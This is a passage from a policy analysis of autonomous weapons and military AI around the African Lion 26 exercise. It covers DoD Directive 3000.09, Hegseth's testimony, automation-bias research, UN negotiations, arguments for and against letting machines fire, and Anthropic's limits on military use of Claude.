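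*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which is reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI rules, also sets more concrete requirements. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or request instructions from an operator. Trained operators have to be able to understand its controls and see its status.

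Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs the agreement of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

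- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles and drones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them

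The ULTRA's machine gun would not need a senior review, because a person selects each target. If Overland AI automated the gun to shoot at soldiers, the gun would need that review even with an operator watching, because no exemption covers autonomous attacks on people. It is less clear whether the Long Range Precision Munition is exempt. Its description as semi-autonomous and "optionally human-on-the-loop" suggests it may have a mode in which it selects targets itself, and a weapon with such a mode is not exempt. The directive does not apply to mines, so it probably does not cover the XM204.

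The directive doesn't apply to Maven either, because Maven isn't a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap. The Tomahawks at Minab flew to a target that people had approved, so the directive would not have required a senior review of the software that recommended the school.

### What changed in 2026

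In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. He also told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

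A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. He warned of friendly fire as well as harm to civilians. Supporters of autonomous weapons could share this practical objection, because a weapon that misidentifies targets also endangers the soldiers beside it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this obscure document became central to a political argument in Washington.

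The deadline passed on 3 September, and in early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it doesn't require a public announcement.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting manual in April, the month African Lion began, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter calls current practice "human in the loop", with people initiating actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages are forecasts and don't authorize any weapon. The manual also warns of serious moral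 and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The meaning of this statement depends on how the department defines "critical" and "select". If Maven narrows 5,000 objects to 50 and an officer approves 20, the officer makes the final choice, but only after the software has excluded 4,950 objects that the officer may never see.

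Congress may write some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill on 10 June that emphasizes human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. This text would bind the Pentagon only if it survived into the final act. A law would be harder to weaken than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

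Hegseth is also reorganizing the military around such weapons. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for that work, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Neither step changes the requirement for human judgment, but both will probably increase the number of weapons that must meet it.

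### Hegseth's testimony

Hegseth appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April, during the exercise. The transcript is in the committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026).

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said she had not yet heard Hegseth rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions, even with nuclear weapons. She then asked why the United States was fighting an unpopular war in Iran, and he answered only about the war. He returned to AI a few minutes later, during an exchange with Senator Mike Rounds about civilian casualties. "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made," he said, in an answer that did not mention nuclear weapons. He called the suggestion that AI might work without one "a classic Anthropic talking point", a reference to the company's conditions for military use of Claude.

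Senator Jacky Rosen asked Hegseth whether there would "always" be a human in the loop when the military uses AI for lethal targeting decisions. Hegseth first criticized Anthropic. When she repeated the question, he said, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." She asked him to confirm the word "always", and he replied that this was part of the department's terms of service and "how we operate". Rosen then cited Directive 3000.09. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, tried to settle the matter by saying the answer was yes. Hegseth said, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely." Near the end of the exchange, he said, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

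Hegseth used the present tense when he ruled out lethal decisions by AI, and he described human involvement as standard practice, but he did not promise that this would always be so. CBS News reported him as saying that AI "would not" make such decisions, which sounds more like a promise than his words in the transcript do.

He also commits to less than Rosen wanted by appealing to the law, because no general US statute requires a person to approve each conventional strike, and the directive she cited allows autonomous weapons after a senior review. The phrase "humans make decisions" could even describe a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon and lets it choose its targets. None of the senators asked him about that case.

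Trump had been firmer in early April. Asked about lethal decisions, he told *Time* magazine, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," as Good Morning America (2026) reported. His remark was not binding, and two months later he ordered the directive rewritten.

### Approval without enough time to judge

Keeping a human in the loop means that someone with the authority to approve a strike must do so before it goes ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that they can make an informed judgment. For that, they also need to see the evidence, understand where it came from, have time to question it and be free to say no.

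As an invented example, suppose software proposes 1,000 targets an hour. One person approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, while ten people splitting them equally would have 36 seconds for each. The table extends the calculation to longer reviews.

| Time for each target | Approvers needed for 1,000 targets an hour |
|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 1 |
| 36 seconds | 10 |
| 3 minutes | 50 |
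| 20 minutes | about 333 |

A person who has 3.6 seconds per target can read a label and click. If ten approvers divide the list, each has 36 seconds per target, which is enough to open the picture and check its date but hardly enough to phone the analyst who labeled it. If all ten have to approve every target, each still has only 3.6 seconds.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 45 of them let five through, while hurried reviewers who catch only 10 let 40 through. In both cases, the log would show that a person had approved every strike. An investigator would need to know how long each approver spent reviewing, what they opened and how many proposals they rejected.

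The rate in the example matches the Army's goal for Maven. According to Small Wars Journal, Anderson pointed to the same difficulty in the Vice News film: software can produce and assess thousands of targeting packages in seconds, more than people can handle alone.

A staff could quickly approve a strike on a rocket launcher in an empty desert and spend half an hour on a building in a town. This works only if somebody sorts the targets correctly first. If Maven does the sorting, a school that its database lists as a barracks may get only a quick review.

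More time doesn't help much without better information. An officer could have studied the Minab entry for ten minutes without finding the mistake, because the database was out of date. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses "meaningful human control" together with limits on design and oversight throughout a system's life. Combining them makes sense because the approver comes last and can't repair a bad database at that point.

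People make mistakes even when they have time and information. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a US Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos argues for keeping human judgment even though his own side made a deadly mistake. A fair comparison would therefore be between a hurried person with software and a tired person without it, rather than a perfect officer.

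### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can make even a long review worthless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a random opinion before they made their final choice. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their identification in more than half of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to closer to 50%.

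The effect is large, but the participants weren't soldiers and could rely only on a fading memory of the picture. An analyst who can still see the picture might resist bad advice better, though having only 3.6 seconds would bring the analyst closer to the experiment's conditions.

How much people know about AI seems to affect whether they rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

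People also miss events that the software fails to flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. Staff who check only what Maven flags risk missing events in the same way.

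Training and design can reduce the problem. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis, so training didn't remove the bias. An exercise like African Lion could copy the method with little extra effort by planting false targets in Maven and counting how many the staff reject.

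In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested changes to the interface with 199 participants who made decisions about food. Some had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, or had to wait for the suggestion to appear. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got the suggestion at once with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. It would also be hard to persuade an army to use these designs, because they work by slowing people down. A reasonable compromise would be to use them for buildings and other targets that can wait, but not when a missile is seconds away.

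Combat has produced similar errors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews were supposed to supervise the system, but they had very little time and little independent information with which to contradict it.

### International law and the UN talks

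No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of armed conflict applies. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on people and states whatever weapon they use. None explicitly requires a person to approve each shot, but it is hard to see how a commander could weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing roughly what a weapon will attack.

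Countries have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the treaty's review conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to have a group of experts draw up an "instrument" within two years. The experts may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, but the conference did not authorize them to negotiate a treaty. The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to complete one by the end of 2026.

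The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly can vote by majority, but its resolutions don't bind countries as a treaty would.

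About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had already weakened the draft in September. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The Agadir drill would probably have met the requirement for a person to check targets, depending on what counted as a check. The US therefore seems to have objected more to keep its options open than because of what its soldiers did in Morocco.

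Morocco's position is less clear. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) lists Morocco and Ghana, two of the four hosts of African Lion, among 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Morocco later endorsed a non-binding, US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which doesn't ban such weapons. It is unclear whether Morocco was among the 163 states in October. Hosting the tests doesn't contradict its earlier call for a ban as long as people select the targets, but its position would become awkward if an American company brought an ULTRA with an automated gun to Cap Draa.

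## Arguments for and against letting machines decide to fire

Three Americans at African Lion 26 gave CBS News reasons that bear on whether machines should decide to fire, though nobody quoted from the exercise called outright for weapons that fire without a person's approval. Gen. Anderson talked about rival countries, Lt. Gasparri about soldiers' lives, and an officer who asked not to be named about responsibility. They were answering a reporter, so the numbered versions of their arguments below add some steps they left unsaid.

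### Competition with rivals

Anderson told CBS News that it would be "foolish not to adopt it because our adversaries will". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adversaries will adopt the technology.
2. A force without it will be at a disadvantage against a force that has it.
3. The United States should not accept that disadvantage.
4. Therefore, the United States should adopt the technology.

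Whether this argument supports letting machines fire depends on what Anderson meant by "it". If he meant software that helps people decide, such as Maven, the premises are easy to accept, but the conclusion doesn't support letting any machine fire by itself. If he meant machines that fire without approval, he would need evidence that rivals are adopting those machines in particular and gaining from them. He had just talked about AI taking over lethal decisions, which suggests he meant such machines. But he also defended human control in the Vice News film, so he may have meant military AI in general.

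US rivals are working on weapons that choose their own targets. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian's *US, China race to build AI weapons* cited two US officials who said that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions by itself. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a Georgetown University study of the Chinese army's requests to suppliers, including requests for swarms that find, track and attack targets on their own. The army may not yet have what it requested. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but the algorithm it advertised lets drones plan their flight paths under jamming, which is different from choosing targets.

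The best evidence came on 6 July 2026, two months after the exercise, when about six Russian drones flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation, which found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. People had picked the gas station, and the software picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials supplied much of the evidence, and the wreckage that reporters saw came from two similar drones. But the account is convincing because investigators could read the code on the drone's minicomputer, a model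 that sells from $249.

So Russia, at least, has used such weapons, but it is less clear that an army without them is at a disadvantage. The philosopher Sparrow (2007) predicted in *Killer Robots* that armies would feel pressure to drop human approval because battles would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the radio link. He wrote that once one country could do without approval, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. Jamming has since become a serious problem in Ukraine, where many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets.

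An army can deal with much of the jamming and still let a person choose the target. The pilot picks a vehicle, the software locks on, and the drone finishes the attack even if the link fails. Ukraine's defense ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, with people still making the decision. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its lock-on module adds 10% to 20% to a drone's cost and makes hits two to five times as frequent. If so, the cost per hit falls by 40% to 78%. A drone that also chose its own target would have to improve on that, and no published test shows that it would. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* quotes Anthony King of the University of Exeter, who thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war.

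Even a real disadvantage wouldn't settle whether machines should be allowed to decide to fire, because a country can also try to stop its rivals from gaining the advantage. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for the United States, with 4 as the best.

| | Rival refrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| US refrains | 3 | 1 |
| US adopts | 4 | 2 |

The United States gains a point by adopting, whatever the rival does. If the rival has the same preferences, both adopt and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual ban would help only if each side trusted the other enough. If the United States keeps to a ban and the rival secretly breaks it with probability p, the expected US score is 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. This is higher than the 2 points from an open race only if p is below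 one half.

Anderson called the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish" and "disturbing", so he would presumably rather nobody had such weapons than everybody did. That preference is consistent with his argument for adopting them, but it is also a reason to negotiate. Small Wars Journal quotes him calling it a "fallacy" that the world could stop to think and then restart the technology. This is a good objection to pausing all military AI, but a weaker one to banning a single use of it.

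A ban would be hard to verify. Hindustan Times points out that a drone needing a person to choose its target can have the same frame, camera and computer as one that doesn't. They differ in their software and in what the operator did. Investigators could examine the software in Zaporizhzhia because the Russians hadn't encrypted it, which they could easily do next time. Export controls are little help either, because neither of the two main international regimes covers autonomy software for small drones. States can also break a ban in secret. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, three years after the United States renounced them, and then ran a huge secret program.

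The United States hasn't tried very hard to find out whether limits would work. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea were the only countries to vote against October's UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China, the rival that worries American officials most, did not vote against it. In Geneva in November, Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. Russia might well have blocked a treaty even with American support. Yet Ukraine, which has more to fear from Russian cheating than anyone, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted new rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї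 під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

### Soldiers' lives

Gasparri told CBS News that breaching is among the most dangerous military operations and that replacing people with robots would "undoubtedly" save lives. He also admitted to some apprehension about how armies will use autonomous weapons. His argument can be written like this:

1. Breaching and similar tasks put soldiers in great danger.
2. Robots can do some of these tasks in soldiers' place.
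3. Soldiers who stay out of range are much less likely to die.
4. Therefore, using robots for these tasks saves soldiers' lives.

This is a strong argument for using robots, but it would support letting them decide to fire only if they couldn't do the work under remote control. The exercise is evidence that they can, since a person remotely fired the ULTRA's machine gun in the kind of operation where Gasparri estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people.

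There is also evidence from combat. In December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade destroyed Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive carried out entirely with unmanned systems. Remotely controlled vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired at the defenses while drones watched and bombed from above, according to La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma*.

The case for automating the gun depends on what happens when the link to its operator fails. La Tercera quotes David Petraeus, a former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan, who wrote that no commander can count on continuous human control. If the enemy jams an ULTRA that is alone, it can stop shooting, and the army may lose a vehicle. But soldiers crossing open ground under its covering fire may die if the gun stops firing. Software that kept the gun firing could protect them, but it could also mistake them for the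 enemy and shoot them. A second gun with a different link, or a cable that the enemy can't jam, would let a human keep control in some places, though a cable can snag or break.

Removing soldiers also weakens one common reason for firing fast. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement in a doorway because waiting could be fatal, while a robot's operator a kilometer away can wait for a clearer picture and risk only the robot. Gasparri told CBS News that deciding faster than the enemy saves lives, which is surely true when soldiers are within range but becomes less true as robots replace them.

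His argument is about soldiers' lives and leaves out civilians. The crew that launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia was safe, while the people who died were sheltering by an apartment building. An army that can attack without losing soldiers may also attack more often. Sparrow noted in 2007 that armies wanted unmanned aircraft partly because they were cheaper and avoided politically unacceptable casualties.

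Suppose an army makes 10 assaults a year, and four soldiers and three civilians die in each, for a yearly total of 40 soldiers and 30 civilians. With robots, one soldier and three civilians die in each assault, and commanders order 30 assaults a year because they lose fewer soldiers in each. Now 30 soldiers and 90 civilians die. Gasparri would be right that robots had saved soldiers, but total deaths would have risen from 70 to 120. These numbers are invented, and the extra assaults might shorten the war or free people from an occupied town. Historians would have to judge whether armies really fight more when fewer of their soldiers die in each assault. Any such effect would apply to remote-controlled robots as well as to ones that fire by themselves.

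### Responsibility for killing

The unnamed officer said, "We can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer." This could be a statement of fact: an officer stays responsible whatever the computer does. In that case, responsibility is no obstacle to automated weapons, because someone always has it. But he added that he would never be comfortable delegating the decision itself, so he probably meant something closer to this:

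1. Some person must be responsible for each decision to kill.
2. A computer cannot be responsible.
3. If a computer makes the decision, no person is responsible for it.
4. Therefore, a computer must not make decisions to kill.

The claim that no person would be responsible is the controversial part. Philosophers call this lack of a responsible person the "responsibility gap", a term from Matthias's 2004 paper about machines that learn, *The responsibility gap*. Matthias started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. Normally a manufacturer specifies how a machine behaves. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.

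A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this scheme. One of Matthias' examples is an elevator that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't predict this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale, and neither could the people in the building. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

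Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction, and the machine knows that they are surrendering. Sparrow then considered who could be guilty of the war crime:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns and makes its own choices, they can't control it any more than parents control grown children.
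- The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as with artillery shells that may land in the wrong place. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
- The machine can't be guilty in any useful sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer. If a machine could truly suffer, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and there would be little point in building it.

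Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't bear full responsibility themselves. He argued that someone must be answerable for every death because an army owes its enemies at least this, and because the dead soldiers' families deserve to know who killed them and why. He accepted that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objected to a weapon that would typically kill without anyone being to blame.

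The usual reply is that commanders remain accountable for the weapons they deploy. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command solves the problem. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law already deals with people who cause harm by directing others, and recommends work by the legal scholar Neha Jain on doctrines that could cover machines. Michael Robillard goes further and concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us", in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

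This reply works well for today's weapons. People chose the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and other people trained the drone to recognize what it should attack there. Investigators might be unable to name them, but only for lack of evidence. Sparrow himself accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to artillery. Matthias' argument also applies mainly to machines that keep learning in use, while an army can freeze a weapon's software before testing it. A frozen system can still behave unexpectedly in new situations, but a commander who sends it somewhere it was never tested takes a risk that investigators can examine.

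It works less well for a future weapon that has broad orders and uses its own judgment. An army could require a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for everything the weapon does, as navies hold a captain responsible if the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep. This would give the families someone to blame, and Sparrow's worry about fairness would be smaller if the officer were free to refuse. But punishing officers for choices they didn't make is a poor way to prevent more wrong choices unless it makes them more careful about which weapons they send, and for that they would need honest test results.

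The unnamed officer was content for computers to "enable" people who then decide, but leaving the final decision to a person doesn't by itself settle who is responsible. Sparrow asked whether a pilot is really responsible for destroying a target when software has drawn the enemy symbol on the screen. The same question arises for an officer who approves a target that Maven recommends, as staff did with the school at Minab.

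### Would machines follow the law better than soldiers?

The best argument for automated firing may be that it could reduce war crimes, though nobody quoted from the exercise made this argument. An exhausted soldier who has just seen a friend die may shoot out of fear or revenge. Software doesn't feel fear or anger, applies the same rule after twenty hours as after one, and can record every shot. Its designers can also make it wait before firing, because it doesn't need to protect itself. Some experts argue that weapons that work without human involvement are safer, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026).

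This could well become true for some narrow tasks, such as telling tanks from buses. But following rules consistently only helps if the rules are good. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that the developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained it to recognize various civilian targets, including gas stations. A pilot might have refused to attack a gas station with people nearby, but the drone did what it was programmed to do. Machines that always follow their programming would be very useful to an army that wants to commit war crimes.

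Machines' errors also spread differently from soldiers' errors. Suppose a van with a ladder on its roof looks a little like a rocket launcher. Perhaps five of 100 nervous gunners who see such vans would shoot, whereas with 100 guns running identical software, either none would shoot or nearly all would. If testers notice the error, they can correct every gun overnight, which nobody can do with soldiers. If they don't, the guns could do far more harm in a single day than the gunners would have done.

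A fair test would show people and software the same scenes, including some with wounded soldiers and armed police, and count the unlawful shots each fired. There is no such comparison for the weapons in Morocco. Compliance with the duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage is much harder to test, because the advantage depends as much on the commander's plans as on what a camera can show.

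Armies could get much of the benefit without letting software decide to fire. They could give it a veto instead, so that a gun stays locked when the software detects a child or a red cross, even if the soldier pulls the trigger. A mistaken veto could get a soldier killed, so the soldier might need a way to override it. But a veto would guard against shots fired out of fear or revenge, and a person would still have to decide to fire each shot.

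### Escalation by accident

Of the arguments against automated firing that nobody at the exercise made, the best is that two fast automated forces could start a battle that neither government wants. US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that AI would make battles faster and more unpredictable. In a hypothetical border crisis, a gun on one side mistakes a flock of birds for drones and fires. A few shells land across the border, where sensors detect an attack and another gun fires back. If each side responds within five seconds and officers need two minutes to reach each other by phone, the two sides could return fire a total of 24 times before anyone can explain that it was a mistake.

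Even reliable guns will often fire by mistake if there are enough of them. Suppose each gun does so once in 10,000 hours on average. With 1,000 guns along the border, there would be a mistaken shot about every 10 hours. If people checked each target and stopped 99 of every 100 mistakes, there would be a mistaken shot about every six weeks.

People have stopped such sequences before. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But people also start wars, and using machines can sometimes make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have faced much more pressure to strike if the aircraft had carried a crew.

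The danger therefore comes mainly from automatic return fire against people or territory. A country could let machines shoot down incoming weapons on their own but require a person to approve any shot at the side that launched them. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, told Frenkel and colleagues that the big powers were building AI weapons as a deterrent, for "mutually assured destruction". Nuclear deterrence has depended partly on each side knowing roughly what the other has, but Frenkel and colleagues found that it isn't even clear who is ahead in AI weapons.

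### An incoming drone swarm

If 200 small drones flew toward a base at 40 meters a second and radar detected them four kilometers away, the defenders would have 100 seconds to respond. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each target could approve 20 in that time, so approving all 200 would take ten operators working without mistakes or duplicates. Even then, some guns would fire too late. One operator could instead approve a whole engagement, allowing the guns to shoot at any small drone in one sector for the next two minutes.

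The arguments for automated firing are strongest when guns defend a base against drone swarms. Anderson's point about disadvantage holds, since a base that needs separate approval for each target will lose to a large enough swarm. Soldiers' lives depend directly on the guns, and the targets have no people on board. The officer who switches on the guns knows what they will attack, where and for how long, so it is clear who is responsible. It also makes little difference to the enemy whether a person or a computer shot down the drones.

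The guns could still kill the wrong people by hitting a friendly helicopter, as American Patriot batteries hit friendly jets in 2003, or by dropping wreckage on a town. A sensible officer would close the airspace first and leave the guns off when friendly aircraft are near. If software also located the crew that launched the swarm, they would be a different kind of target. They are people, possibly in a village, and killing them a minute later would probably do little to save the base from drones already in the air.

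Some drone attacks are slower. A Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, typically flies at about 180 kilometers an hour, so a crew that detects one 30 kilometers away has ten minutes, enough time for a person to check the target. Ukraine's rules require a person to confirm the attack even when an automatic interceptor is chasing a Shahed, according to 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

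### A person who may be surrendering

The law of war forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows that they want to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to fight, unless they keep fighting or try to escape. A white flag is easy to recognize, but a man who stands up in a trench with one arm raised might be surrendering, waving to a friend or about to throw a grenade. A nearby soldier can shout at him and see what he does.

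A weapon that can only classify a target as a "person" can't make this distinction. In a Ukrainian test about two years ago, ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut and attacked whatever their software recognized there, according to Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the company that made them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers. The operators had no video and no way to intervene, and Glavcom adds that no recording of the attack exists. If one of the soldiers had dropped his rifle and raised his hands, nobody would have seen it. Kokhanovskyi said Ukraine's rules had prevented wider use.

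A soldier can surrender to a machine when a person is watching through its camera. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to the camera of a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The pilots dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines.

Better software could recognize raised hands, perhaps more reliably than a frightened soldier, because a robot can risk waiting and being wrong. But its designers would have to decide how often it should hold fire when it is unsure. If it rarely does, it will kill people who have given up, but if it often does, enemies may commit the war crime of pretending to surrender in order to get close, which is hard to prevent. Recognizing a surrender may also not be enough, since the bomber in Sparrow's hypothetical example correctly recognized one and still attacked.

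Speed matters much less here than against a swarm. A single man in a trench seldom threatens a robot whose operator is a kilometer away, so the robot can stop and wait for the operator to decide. The choice is again difficult when the enemy has jammed the link and soldiers are advancing behind the robot. If the robot holds fire, the man may throw a grenade at the soldiers. But they are close enough to see him, so one of them can decide whether to shoot.

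## Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude

Anthropic's contracts allowed the military to use Claude for many purposes, but not in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits led the Pentagon to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. About two months later, soldiers at the exercise in Morocco used Maven through Claude, according to several unnamed military and industry sources cited by CBS News.

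### Was Claude really in use?

No named official has confirmed that Claude was used at African Lion, but other evidence makes it likely. In March, two people familiar with Maven said that Palantir had used Claude to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. The Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment.

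On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The exercise began five weeks later. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements in June.

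Marine Col. Arlon Smith told Janes on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). His statement doesn't contradict CBS News, because an Army headquarters ran the operations center in Agadir.

Using Claude in May would not have broken Hegseth's orders either. He had told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Claude a danger while demanding more of it. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that it would also be dangerous to remove a working tool overnight during a war.

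### The two excluded uses and the Pentagon's reply

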